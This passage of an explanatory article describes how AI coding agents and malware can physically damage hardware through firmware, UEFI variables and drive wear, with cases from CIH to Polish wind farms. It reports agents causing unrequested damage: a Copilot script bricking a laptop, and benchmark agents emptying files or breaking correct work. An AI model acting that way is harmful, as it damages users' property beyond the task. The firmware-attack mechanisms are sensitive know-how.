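# Physical side effects of software agents that hold ordinary operating system privileges

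## How software reaches the physical parts of a computer

In 2026, Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, wrote and ran a script to adjust a Surface laptop's screen backlight, after which the laptop would no longer start, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked*, which summarises a report by The Register. Notebookcheck reported that in June of that year, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that a solid-state drive had received about 37 terabytes of writes in 21 days while Codex saved diagnostic logs to it.

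A physical side effect is an unintended change to hardware, such as wear, heat damage or a device that no longer starts, that software causes while doing something else. Programs have been able to cause such changes for decades, but AI systems now issue many of the commands. A coding agent writes, runs and tests programs by issuing commands, and a computer-use agent operates the machine through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Either kind of agent can access whatever its account can, unless a sandbox restricts it. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, around the files, devices and network addresses a program can reach.

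The phrase "side effects" came into AI safety from work on robots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not account for the vase, and no designer can list in advance every object the robot might damage. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built the problem into small simulated worlds, where a score hidden from the agent measured whether it had behaved safely. Researchers have since applied the term to agents built on language models. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends it to reading. In its test worlds, looking at something can permanently change what the agent can do later.

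### From a program to the backlight

Even a harmless request, such as dimming the screen, passes through most of the layers between a program and the hardware. On a Linux desktop, the program normally sends the desired brightness to the login service, a background program that tracks who is using the machine, rather than controlling the hardware directly. The service's manual page, *org.freedesktop.login1(5)*, describes this as a way for unprivileged programs to reach hardware settings "in a controlled way". Permission depends on the user. According to *Support the new SetBrightness logind API* (Damhet, 2019), which added the feature to a small brightness tool, an unprivileged user with an active session may change their own backlight.

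The login service then passes the level to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux presents most devices as files, and every file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions to read, write or execute it, according to ArchWiki. The kernel checks those permissions against the account making the request. It accepts the login service's request because the service runs with high privileges. An ordinary program would usually fail to write to the same file directly unless its account had been given access.

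The file is connected to a driver, a piece of software inside the kernel that operates one kind of device. The system has already checked the program's permission by this point, so the remaining check is whether the value makes sense. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *ACPI video extensions*, the laptop's firmware (software stored in a device's own memory chip that starts and runs the device) supplies a list of supported brightness levels, and the driver offers programs ten choices, numbered 0 to 9. The driver passes the chosen level to the firmware, which changes the brightness.

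On some laptops, software also goes through the embedded controller to reach the hardware. This small chip manages the battery, fans, keyboard and backlight, though its exact duties vary by model. Dadap (2021), in *platform/x86*, submitted a Linux driver for some notebook designs in which this chip drives the backlight. The chip dims the backlight by switching it on and off so quickly that the eye sees a steady, dimmer light.

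Windows does this a little differently. Microsoft's *Supporting brightness controls on integrated display panels* describes a monitor driver, included with Windows, that takes brightness requests from programs and passes them to either the display driver or the firmware. Levels run from 0 to 100. When using the firmware, Windows sets only levels that the firmware has already reported as available. If neither route works, the monitor driver offers no brightness control and does not try values to see what happens.

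The software layers above the embedded controller check first whether the user has permission to make a request, and then whether the requested value is acceptable. User accounts exist only in the operating system, and messages to the controller generally don't identify the account that sent them. A program that addresses the controller directly bypasses the checks in the upper layers, leaving only whatever checks the controller's own firmware performs, which differ between manufacturers.

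The controller also does more than dim the screen. According to Keith Short, a software engineer on Google's ChromeOS, the one in a Chromebook powers up the main processor in the right sequence, scans the keyboard, monitors temperatures, runs the fans and manages charging. Chromium OS's *Embedded Controller (EC)* describes software that also includes a module for verified boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. On Surface devices, according to the Linux kernel documentation, the equivalent chip reports battery and temperature readings, sets the cooling mode and, on some models, handles the keyboard and touchpad. That list doesn't include screen brightness, so some laptops may adjust brightness without using the embedded controller. Because one chip can handle so many tasks, a malformed message about one task may disrupt another.

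Servers have a larger chip of this kind, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It is a separate small computer on the motherboard that lets staff control the server remotely. It usually stays on when the server is off, and it can restart the server, adjust its fans and update its firmware. Staff normally reach the BMC over a network, but an administrator on the server itself can often reach it too.

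### Accounts, drivers and device groups

Processors run ordinary programs in a restricted state called user mode. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that a program in user mode cannot access memory reserved for the operating system, so its crash does not crash other programs. A program run from an ordinary user account can change that user's files, use the network, play sound, and run the processor and the drive at full load. It normally cannot install a driver or rewrite the firmware that starts the machine.

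An administrator account (root, on Linux) can change any operating system setting. Its programs still run in user mode, but the kernel will do more on their behalf, including loading new drivers, starting firmware updates and changing UEFI variables. UEFI is the standard that startup firmware on modern PCs follows, and its variables are settings that the firmware keeps in permanent memory. One of them holds the order in which the machine tries its drives when it starts. Reinstalling the operating system does not necessarily reset these settings, because they are not stored on the drive.

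Kernel drivers have the broadest access. Their job is to exchange signals directly with the hardware. All kernel-mode code shares one region of memory, so nothing isolates a driver from other drivers or from the operating system. Microsoft notes that a driver that writes to the wrong address can corrupt data belonging to either, and that a driver crash brings down the whole system.

A badly designed driver can give user-mode programs this access. In a December 2021 post, Microsoft described a reporting centre that automatically analyses suspect drivers. It looks for dangerous behaviours, including the ability to expose kernel, physical or device memory to user-mode programs. Drivers with confirmed flaws go onto a blocklist, which at the time Microsoft applied by default to certain classes of Windows machines. An account's reach therefore depends on which drivers are installed as well as on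 the type of account.

Secure Boot, a firmware feature that lets only signed software start the computer, limits the administrator's reach, partly by triggering kernel lockdown. Red Hat's *Lockdown* distinguishes Secure Boot from kernel lockdown, a Linux feature that stops even an administrator from modifying the running kernel. The two are usually active together. According to the manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown turns on automatically when a PC starts in Secure Boot mode, and it then restricts the special files that give programs direct access to memory and to input and output ports.

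In March 2026 Artem Tashkinov complained to the Linux kernel developers that this combination blocked raw access to a processor's power and temperature settings, even though Intel documents them publicly. Wysocki (2026), in *x86/msr + lockdown*, replied that Linux already has a driver for limiting power, and asked what was wrong with using it. As with the backlight, there is a narrow route through a driver written for the device and a raw route around it. Tashkinov has a point that the driver may not offer everything a legitimate user wants. But someone who turns Secure Boot off for an unrelated reason, such as a game or a home-made driver, may unknowingly reopen the raw route. Microsoft's statement on the Surface flaw named two preconditions, administrator privileges and a Secure Boot feature that the user had already disabled.

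On Linux, groups can make the gap between an ordinary account and an administrator much smaller than it looks. A group is a list of accounts that share a permission, and many groups exist only to grant access to hardware. The Debian Wiki lists them. One group gives its members full and direct access to serial ports, the simple connections that developers use to communicate with circuit boards. Others cover sound, cameras, optical drives and removable storage. Members of the "sudo" group can run any command as administrator. The "disk" group gives its members raw access to drives, bypassing the file system and its permissions. The wiki calls this "mostly equivalent to root access" and advises that users should never belong to the group.

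Developers accumulate these memberships because somebody who programs a circuit board joins the serial group to get past an error message and has no reason to leave it afterwards. Some systems grant the memberships from the start. *Raspberry Pi Default Groups* (apnorton, 2017) lists fifteen groups for the default account on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists. They include "sudo", the serial group, and three groups for the pins and internal connections through which the board controls other electronics. apnorton was setting up a new account and wanted it to have only the permissions it needed. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal inherits all of the developer's groups, even if its task is to fix a spelling mistake on a web page.

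Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers might want a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside any room with delicate electronic equipment, even when it has no plan to mop there. To measure such potential influence, they considered "empowerment", which is roughly the amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry into the future state of its surroundings. They noted that a button that cuts the power to a million houses would count as only one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. Counting an account's permissions has the same flaw, since membership of the "disk" group alone gives more potential influence than membership of a dozen harmless groups.

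### Heat, power, firmware, peripherals and wear

Software can affect hardware by controlling heat, power, firmware and peripherals. It controls heat through the fans, the cooling mode and the temperature limits. Control over power covers the processor's voltage and power limits, battery charging and the current supplied through the ports. Control over firmware covers the contents of the memory chips, including the UEFI variables. The peripherals are speakers, cameras and connected devices, each with its own limits that the main operating system may have little information about.

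The first three usually require an administrator account or a driver that exposes the control to other accounts. Access to peripherals varies more, since an ordinary account has to be able to play a sound or use a camera. A computer also has many separate parts where something can go wrong. Kaspersky, the antivirus company, observed in 2015 that practically any standalone piece of hardware came with rewritable firmware, sometimes more than one piece of it.

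Software can cause wear without any special control over the hardware. The memory cells in a solid-state drive tolerate a limited number of rewrites. Manufacturers express this limit as write endurance, the amount of data that a drive is rated to have written to it over its life, measured in terabytes. Any account that can save a file can use up some of this endurance. Permission checks correctly allow each write because each is legitimate, but they evaluate actions individually and don't account for the cumulative wear. The logging in the Codex case could therefore use up a drive without any unusual privilege.

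### Protections below the operating system

Antivirus developers mostly disbelieved old stories about viruses that burned out monitors or shook hard drives to pieces. Kaspersky recounts that they considered some of these feats possible in theory but said built-in protections prevented them. That answer still holds up fairly well for heat. Short describes how a Chromebook's embedded controller turns on the fans as temperatures rise and, in extreme heat, slows the main processor or cuts its power completely. Modern processors also have their own temperature sensors and shutdown limits. A program that overworks a healthy laptop will therefore usually slow it down or make it switch off and lose unsaved work, although years of running hot can still age the parts.

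Many devices protect their firmware by accepting an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. This keeps out altered or accidental contents, but a faulty official update still passes because the signature only verifies where the update came from. A write-protect switch is cruder but in one respect stronger, because it blocks changes electrically and software cannot override it. However, somebody may have to open the case before a legitimate update, so few owners of ordinary computers ever use one. Some boards carry a backup copy of the firmware and start from it if the main copy fails its checks. The backup doesn't prevent damage to the main copy, but it makes the damage much easier to recover from.

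The operating system must be able to change UEFI variables, so a manufacturer cannot lock them along with the rest of the firmware. Safety therefore depends on how well the startup firmware handles missing settings or unexpected values. A drive can report how much of its write endurance has been used, but it cannot distinguish useful writes from useless ones.

When the protections fail, software may "brick" a device, leaving it unable to start. A soft brick can be repaired with software, for instance by loading fresh firmware from a memory stick, while a hard brick needs special equipment or new parts. Kaspersky's example is the CIH virus, which overwrote the startup firmware of some PCs. Owners could not restore the firmware at home, but a workshop with the right equipment could rewrite or replace the chip. Kaspersky does not really consider this physical damage, since the boards could be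 made to work again.

That seems too generous from the owner's point of view. Kaspersky itself adds that a hard drive with tampered firmware could in principle be restored with specialised equipment, but that in practice it is thrown away because a new drive costs less. Whether a brick is soft or hard therefore depends on the tools available as well as the state of the chip. For the same reason, the definition of a physical side effect includes a device that no longer starts, even when all its components are electrically sound.

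### The model and the harness

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary program around the model that passes it tasks, runs its commands and keeps its logs. Either can cause a physical side effect. In the Copilot case, the model reportedly wrote the script that ran. In the Codex case, the writes came from the harness's logging and not from any choice by the model, so a better-behaved model would not have slowed the wear on the drive.

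Research on harm from agents has concentrated on what the model chooses to do. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench*. Each task had one automatic test for whether the agent had finished the job and another for whether it had caused a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent had to merge a file into another with a script that could run repeatedly without adding the same material twice. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Across the leading agents tested, 95% of tasks were completed, but only 37% were completed without the damage. The best agent completed fewer than 45% without it.

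Those figures don't measure how often accidents happen in everyday work, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by rewording tasks until an earlier, weaker agent both finished the job and did the harm, and then kept the best examples. The damage was to files, access rights and data, not hardware. But the same pattern carries over to hardware. The agent completes the task, the user sees that it worked, and the damage is somewhere the user has no reason to look. A worn drive fits this pattern better than a deleted file, because it works normally until late in its life.

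It is not always clear whether an agent's behavior comes from its model or its harness. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) used 365 tasks in six domains to test what agents do when a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. Many agents damaged work that had been correct. Putting the same model in a different harness changed both how often this happened and how the damage occurred, so a model's damage rate in one harness may not hold in another.

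## Malware that destroyed device firmware

The best-documented cases of software disabling hardware are deliberate attacks, partly because attacks attract investigators and an accident on one person's laptop rarely does. Attacks are also a fair guide to what hardware will accept from any program with enough privileges. An agent that disables a device by mistake sends it much the same commands as an attacker would, and the device usually has no way to distinguish them.

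### The CIH virus

Chen Ing-hau, a university student in Taiwan, wrote the CIH virus in 1998. That August, Richard Wang of the antivirus company Sophos described it in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (1998) as the first virus to successfully attack a PC's startup firmware. CIH hid inside ordinary Windows programs and spread to others as people used them. On a set date, 26 April in the best-known version, it overwrote the beginning of each hard drive, which made the files hard to reach. It also overwrote a small part of the startup firmware, which left the computer unable to start. Researchers at first noticed only the attack on the drives, and they recognised the attack on the firmware a few days before one version was due to activate.

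Malware could overwrite startup firmware because it was stored in flash memory, which software can rewrite in place. Flash memory let owners install bug fixes themselves, whereas changing the firmware on older chips meant taking the chip out, erasing it under ultraviolet light and reprogramming it in a dedicated machine. Flash chips had a built-in lock, but it was meant to prevent accidental writes caused by electrical noise, and the chip makers published how to open it. Ducklin (2018), in *20 years ago today! What we can learn from the CIH virus…*, called this "security through obscurity". Nobody checked firmware signatures in those days, so the chip stored whatever a program wrote to it.

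Many boards also had a jumper, a small removable connector that could block writing electrically. According to F-Secure's *Virus:DOS/CIH*, this protection was usually off by default. Manufacturers shipped machines that way to make upgrades easier, and Virus Bulletin noted that some had begun to leave out the jumper and make the board permanently writable to save money. Kaspersky described boards on which the write-protect switch had no effect, and others on which software could override it, so their owners could not tell by looking that the switch did not protect them.

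Windows 95 and 98 did little to stop a program from reaching the chip. Microsoft had designed them to run older software, which relied on broad access to the machine, and an ordinary program could give itself kernel privileges without an administrator's password. Windows NT, which Microsoft then sold mainly to businesses, kept ordinary programs out of the kernel much more strictly, and CIH did not work on it. But NT did not protect the chip itself, and an administrator could still reach it by installing a driver.

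CIH spread partly through pirated software, but F-Secure also lists several reputable companies that distributed it by accident. IBM shipped a batch of infected new PCs in March 1999, a month before the virus's trigger date. Yamaha distributed an infected copy of the firmware update program for one of its CD recorders.

### How many machines, and at what cost

Counts of affected computers from the days after 26 April 1999 vary widely. CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia* (1999), an Associated Press story, reported about 300,000 damaged computers each in Turkey and South Korea, but only 70 infected ones in the United States by midday on the Monday. A South Korean vice minister estimated that the virus had hit nearly 4% of the country's computers, while industry officials said up to 15%, at a cost of up to $250 million. If 300,000 machines were 4%, 15% would be more than 1.1 million. In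 China, state media reported at least 7,600 damaged machines, and the head of an antivirus company estimated 100,000. The company stood to gain from a high estimate, but it was also taking calls from affected users.

Linux Today's *Chernobyl virus wipes out Windows computers worldwide* quoted a Washington Post total of more than 600,000 computers, with damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The figures for Turkey and South Korea alone add up to 600,000, so the world total is probably based on round numbers that the two governments gave during the crisis.

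Later accounts tend to repeat two other figures. Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* (2026) gives 60 million infected computers and $40 million in damage. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *CIH (computer virus)* also gives around 60 million computers, but puts the damage at one billion Taiwan dollars, or about US$36 million, which may be the source of the $40 million figure. These numbers imply less than a dollar of damage per infected computer. This is possible because people removed many copies of the virus before it could do anything, but the total damage is far below what the press reported for South Korea alone. The 1999 total of several hundred thousand damaged machines seems the most reliable of these figures, though it is also rough.

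None of the totals separates wiped drives from destroyed firmware. Ducklin recalls that Sophos estimated at the time that about 75% of computers in the UK were immune to the firmware attack because the virus's method did not work on their chips. If that proportion held worldwide, which is a guess, no more than about 150,000 of the 600,000 computers would have lost their firmware. *Chernobyl Plus 7 Years* (Skoudis, 2006) includes a reader's recollection of a bakery in Slovenia where ten computers failed one after another. None of their motherboards was damaged, and the reader eventually recovered the data from every machine.

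When CIH overwrote a computer's firmware, the repair depended on how the manufacturer had attached the chip that stored it. Some boards still had the chip in a socket, so a technician could remove it, restore its contents with a chip programmer and put it back. On many others the manufacturer had soldered the chip down, and the owner usually had to buy a new motherboard. Both kinds of failure are hard bricks. Wang concluded that CIH had much the same effect as a virus that damaged hardware, because the repair involved replacing hardware.

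Sophos analysts ran viruses on purpose, so they risked damaging their own test machines. Ducklin describes how they disconnected the line that allowed writing to the startup chip on each vulnerable machine and rewired it through a switch on the front panel. They wanted to avoid dead computers, but they were more concerned about a machine that still seemed to work after a subtle firmware change, because wiping and reinstalling the whole disk would not have fixed it. With the switch, only a person standing at the machine could allow a firmware change. The same kind of switch is also an option for machines that run agents.

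Ducklin writes that the firmware-destroying part of CIH never caught on, apart from a few imitations. A likely reason is that destroying firmware makes no money. An IT professional interviewed for IT Brew's *Lumen reports rare tailor-made router compromise and the security you can control* (2024) said that a later attack of this kind was rare because the attacker gains nothing from it. A criminal can rent out a hijacked router or hold a company's files to ransom, but a dead device is worth nothing. If that explanation is right, the rarity of these attacks is weak evidence that devices are hard to brick, and no evidence that accidental damage is unlikely, since accidents need no motive.

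### The router attack of October 2023

On 25 October 2023, customers of an American internet provider started to complain that their routers had stopped working and showed a steady red light. Support staff told callers that the whole unit needed replacing. Black Lotus Labs (2024), the threat research team of the telecoms company Lumen, found that 49% of the provider's modems had vanished from public scans of the internet within 72 hours, and called the attack Pumpkin Eclipse. The team did not name the provider, but Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024) identified it as Windstream, whose customers said they had to exchange their dead routers. Newsio's *Mystery malware destroys 600,000 routers from a single ISP during 72-hour span* (2024) reported that Windstream had still not explained the incident when the findings came out in May 2024.

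Most coverage, including TechSpot's *Unknown hackers disabled more than 600,000 routers*, gives a total of over 600,000 routers, a number from the first version of Black Lotus Labs' findings. On 7 June 2024, after hearing from a vendor or partner, the team changed it to "hundreds of thousands". They now believed that the attack had mainly hit routers from one manufacturer, ActionTec, and that other models might have dropped out of the scans because the provider was trying to limit the damage. A scan counts the devices that answer from the internet, so it can't distinguish a router the provider has taken offline from a dead one. The 49% figure has the same weakness. Between 27 and 28 October, the number of internet addresses with an ActionTec device behind them fell by about 179,000. That comparison covers only one day and is not a total, but the true number of destroyed routers could be well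 below 600,000.

The evidence for an attack is the malware. Black Lotus Labs found connections between the provider's network and a server that distributed Chalubo, a program known since 2018 that gives its operator remote control of a router. One of the files involved had a build date of 25 October, the day the outage began. Lumen counted more than 330,000 addresses infected with Chalubo worldwide in a 30-day period that October, but only one of the roughly 45 control panels that criminals used to manage infected devices took part in the destruction. Whoever was behind it apparently chose a widely available tool, perhaps to be harder to identify, and used it for a purpose its developers had not intended.

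As of June 2024, the investigators had not recovered the component that did the damage. They inferred that it had corrupted the firmware because the routers had to be replaced, whereas a factory reset fixes most other faults. They also didn't know how the attacker got in. They suspected weak passwords or an exposed administration page because they could find no published flaw in the two main models. TechSpot reported that the attackers had not exploited any flaw, but nobody had established this. Black Lotus Labs could not connect the attack to any known group and did not think a government was responsible.

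They were still highly confident that the damage was deliberate, for two reasons. It had stopped at the edge of one provider's network, whereas attacks on a router model usually show up wherever people own that model. It had also seemed to affect more than one company's routers, which a manufacturer's own faulty update would not do. The June revision considerably weakens the second argument. A faulty update could also have stayed inside one network, because providers commonly manage the updates for the routers they supply. The malware still makes an attack the better explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial, even though the researchers could observe traffic across the world.

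A large part of the provider's territory was rural, and Black Lotus Labs said people there may have lost access to emergency services, remote medical appointments and crop monitoring during the harvest. One subscriber with three children and two adults working from home said the outage cost the household more than $1,500, mostly in lost business. Black Lotus Labs could recall only one earlier attack of the same type, AcidRain, which preceded a military invasion, and none that had required replacing so many devices.

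### The Polish wind and solar farms

Investigators had much better evidence about an attack two years later. On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) raises the count to more than 30 grid connection points, the substations through which such farms deliver their electricity. These substations are typically unstaffed. A controller in each one sends readings to the local grid operator and relays the operator's commands back.

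Most of the farms used controllers from the same manufacturer, and the installers had left the default password on a built-in account that could change the firmware. The attackers used this account to send the controllers corrupted firmware through the normal update function, and the controllers then restarted repeatedly without becoming usable. CERT Polska worked from an event log and the corrupted file, and the manufacturer independently confirmed what had happened.

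A signature check is meant to stop this kind of attack. The manufacturer had added one in a later version of the firmware, but it was off by default, and nobody had turned it on for any of the controllers at the farms that were new enough to have it. It might not have helped much anyway, because it had a flaw that let attackers get around it, which was fixed only in a still later version. The idea was not new, since the US standards agency NIST had drafted guidelines for signed startup firmware on PCs in 2009.

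The attackers disabled other equipment without updating its firmware. At sites with controllers from a second manufacturer, they logged in as root, again with a default password, and deleted the system's files. At two sites they deleted essential files from protection relays, the devices that detect electrical faults and isolate them, and the relays shut down and would not restart. Installing the relays as their manufacturer recommended would have disabled the default account automatically. An administrator password that the attackers did not know seems to have protected some of the computers that displayed the state of a substation. The attackers tried to break it, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

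The broken controllers handled communication, so the grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, but that the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which had no publicly known record of destructive attacks. It left open whether a second group, Sandworm, had taken part. During the same campaign, the attackers ran a script at a manufacturing company that destroyed files but did not affect firmware. CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote most of the script.

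The August report describes an attack on the same day at a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. The attackers put industrial controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, so the controllers were soft bricks in the terms used here. No customer lost heat or electricity, but the reset erased logs that investigators would have wanted. As they left, the attackers also corrupted the storage of the controller through which they had entered the plant. A factory reset did not restore that controller, and CERT Polska's laboratory could not recover any data from it.

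Contractors were doing maintenance at the power plant that day, so the staff assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the wind farms. Without that knowledge, the attack might have been recorded as a contractor's error.

### Valid commands that damage machinery

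Stopping a turbine is a normal controller operation, and the plant recovered quickly. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, did much more damage with valid commands. It took over controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The controllers kept working, and the motors ran on the kind of instructions they received every day. Spinning this way over time wore out or broke the centrifuges. Fresh firmware could not have repaired them, and checking the signature on the motors' firmware would not have prevented the damage, because that firmware was working correctly. The damage was more like the wear on a solid-state drive from too many legitimate writes than like the damage CIH caused.

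### Maintenance functions

CIH, the router attack and the corrupted Polish controllers share a different mechanism, in which the attacker used a maintenance function that the device offered to any administrator. Manufacturers need a way to replace faulty firmware after a device has been sold, and the device generally has no means of detecting whether the person replacing it is malicious. The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in Poland. For the routers, Black Lotus Labs concluded from the outcome that the attacker had used a malicious firmware update. CIH fits slightly less well because it wrote to the chip directly rather than through a manufacturer's update program, but it relied on the same ability to rewrite the chip, which manufacturers had left enabled for upgrades.

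Removing the ability to update firmware would be a poor solution, because devices would then keep their security flaws for life. The attackers mostly struggled to get the necessary privileges. CIH had to break into the Windows kernel, and the attackers in Poland had to get through each site's firewall before they could use the default passwords. A coding agent that someone starts from an administrator's terminal already has those privileges, so the barriers that delayed the attackers do not stop it from damaging firmware by mistake.

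Signature checks are more useful here, if they are switched on. They would stop an agent from installing firmware it had altered, but not from installing a genuine update at a bad moment, such as just before the battery runs out. They also don't cover the firmware's settings, and several laptops have failed to start because ordinary software deleted those settings or overfilled the memory that stores them.

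## Laptops disabled by deleted or overfilled firmware settings

Some Samsung laptops stopped working when their owners tried out Linux on them. *UEFI boot live-usb bricks SAMSUNG 530U3C,np700z5c laptop*, a bug report that tadazmas sent to Ubuntu's developers, describes a laptop that showed a black screen when started from a memory stick and then would not turn on again. A warranty repair replaced the motherboard. Until the failure happened a second time, tadazmas thought it was unrelated to Linux. Sixty-six people marked the report as affecting them, but some may have had laptops of the same model that still worked.

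Developers first suspected a Linux driver for Samsung laptops, which Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, had built with Samsung's help. They quickly disabled it, according to The Register's *Samsung laptops can be NUKED by ANY OS* (2013). Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who worked on firmware and power management, explained on his blog, mjg59, in June 2013 that the driver had only started the problem. It seems to have made the firmware try to write to a restricted area of memory, and the processor reported a serious hardware error. Linux then saved a record of the error in the UEFI variables, which survive a restart and can preserve details of a crash that don't reach the ordinary logs. The record took up too much of the memory that holds the variables, and the firmware failed the next time the laptop started.

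The change to the laptop's firmware settings was unintended. The owner wanted to look at an operating system, and the kernel was saving a crash report.

### The same failure under Windows

In February 2013, Garrett disabled a Samsung laptop on which he had never run Linux. He used a small Windows program, run as administrator, that only saved UEFI variables. The program stored less data than Microsoft required Windows 8 machines to have room for. bit-tech's *Linux acquitted in Samsung laptop UEFI deaths* (2013) concluded that ordinary use of Windows might also trigger the fault, but gave no example.

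Garrett called it "pretty obviously a firmware bug". The UEFI specification expressly allows an operating system to write variables, and he argued that filling the memory should never stop a computer from starting. He had seen similar bugs in the sample firmware that Intel supplies to manufacturers, but Intel had fixed those early in 2012. He advised avoiding UEFI on Samsung laptops and using the older startup mode, which required Windows users to reinstall the system.

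Accounts differ on how to repair a disabled laptop. bit-tech wrote that restoring the firmware needed factory equipment. Walton (2013), in *Samsung Laptop UEFI Bugs*, had earlier reported that disconnecting the power and the small motherboard battery was enough, but was no longer sure that this always worked. Walton thought that if the harmful data was in flash memory, the owner would have to send the laptop to Samsung or buy a new motherboard. Garrett's later explanation makes this more likely, because manufacturers typically keep the variables in the same flash chip as the firmware, and flash memory holds its contents without power. tadazmas did get a new motherboard, but this doesn't show that one was necessary, because a service centre might replace a board that it could have revived.

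### Five attempts at a repair

The kernel developers couldn't change Samsung's firmware, so they had to keep Linux from triggering the fault. They first stopped the Samsung driver from loading on any machine that had started in UEFI mode. This prevented the original crash, but Linux needed the driver to control some of the hardware. Readers of Garrett's blog complained that they had lost control of the fans or the keyboard backlight.

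The firmware fault remained, and other software could still fill the memory. Garrett had found that a Samsung laptop might not start once the memory was more than half full, as The Register's *How to survive a UEFI BOOT-OF-DEATH on Samsung laptops* reported in March 2013. The second repair therefore stopped Linux from saving a variable if doing so would fill more than 50% of the memory, as measured by the firmware.

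This was safe, but it sometimes stopped people from saving settings even after they had made room. Software has to rewrite flash memory in whole blocks, which is impractical for every small change, so when a program deletes a variable, the firmware just marks it as inactive and clears the space later. Until then, the firmware tends to count the space as used. Suppose the memory is half full and the owner deletes half of what is in it. Only a quarter of the memory now holds anything useful, but the firmware still reports that half is in use, and Linux still refuses to save anything. Some machines cleared the space after one restart, while others needed two or did not clear it at all.

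The developers then tried having Linux add up the sizes of the active variables itself. But each variable takes up some extra space, and they had to guess how much because the amount differs between manufacturers. The total also left out variables that the firmware makes available only during startup. Counting them then would have crashed the kernel on some machines.

Meanwhile, Samsung told the developers its laptops needed no more than 5 KB of free space, so the developers replaced the 50% limit with a 5 KB reserve. They hoped any firmware with so little space left would clear out its deleted variables at the next start. But some firmware did so only when the operating system tried to save something that didn't fit.

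The fifth version deals with this by trying to trigger a cleanup by the firmware. If a new variable would use up part of the reserve, Linux first requests more space than is left. The cleanup should then happen either immediately or at the next restart. Linux checks the space again, and if there is still too little, it saves nothing and returns an error to the program. Garrett said this worked in every situation he had tested, but added that "it's firmware, so who knows" whether it would break something for someone else.

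These repairs did not protect Windows from the same fault, which only a firmware change could do. In June 2013, a reader of Garrett's blog installed new Samsung firmware on a laptop where Linux had always failed to start, and Linux then ran. The reader found no announcement of the update, so other owners may not have known about it.

Other manufacturers' firmware handled full memory better. In 2018, a user told the Linux kernel mailing list that crash records seemed to have filled a computer's variable memory. The user couldn't add an entry to the list of systems the computer could start, and trying to delete the records froze the kernel, but the computer still started.

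### Deleted settings

In January 2016, the owner of an MSI notebook asked for help on the Arch Linux forum. The owner and a friend had wanted to get rid of a bloated installation. Instead of reformatting the drive, they disconnected the parts they wanted to keep and had the system delete all its files, because they thought it would be fun to watch it fail. Afterwards the screen stayed off, and the drive light came on for a second and went out, according to the owner's description in Gadgets 360.

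The files they deleted included the UEFI variables, which Linux presents as files. Peter Jones, the developer who later wrote the repair, said that the firmware on such laptops used the variables to store data that it needed at startup and could not recreate. The notebook's firmware was presumably still on the chip, but it couldn't pass its power-on checks without that data. The Next Web's *Running a single delete command in Linux can permanently brick some laptops* (2016) was therefore probably wrong to say that the firmware was "missing entirely".

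The owner returned the notebook to the manufacturer under warranty. In *Remounting efivars as ro to safeguard hardware. Best practice?* (graysky, 2016), a discussion on the same forum, another member described a friend whose ThinkPad failed the same way during a test of how much of a Linux system would survive the deletion. Nobody has published a count of such failures. Both known owners were deleting everything on purpose, and The Next Web noted that few people would risk their own machine to find out whether it was affected.

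Even on a machine with sound firmware, the deletion could remove the list of installed systems, so none would start until the owner repaired the list. One forum member thought anybody who erases a whole system should expect this and have a rescue disk ready. Another replied that erasing one operating system should not affect the others on the same computer, let alone the hardware. The second view seems fairer to the two owners, who had accepted losing everything in that installation, because nothing about deleting files suggested a risk to the motherboard.

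### Why settings look like files

Linux's older method of changing UEFI variables could not handle variables larger than 1,024 bytes. According to *efivarfs* in the Linux kernel documentation, this limit came from a draft of the specification, and the standard's developers had dropped it before the first full release. Garrett wrote a replacement, efivarfs, which presents each variable as a file that programs can read, change or delete with ordinary tools.

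flussence (2016), on the Linux news site LWN, preferred the older method. To delete a variable that way, a program had to write its name to a special control file, so someone who deleted a whole directory tree would not have deleted the settings by accident. Garrett replied that the developers needed a new method anyway and a file system had "seemed cleaner". At the time, he said, they had no reason to expect firmware to be so fragile. He added, "Hindsight, etc."

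Some programs need to change these settings. A Linux installer has to add the new system to the list that the firmware reads at startup. Another program manages the keys for Secure Boot. Administrators who set up many machines also use scripts that change the startup list, and Garrett had such scripts himself.

### The dispute over who should have prevented it

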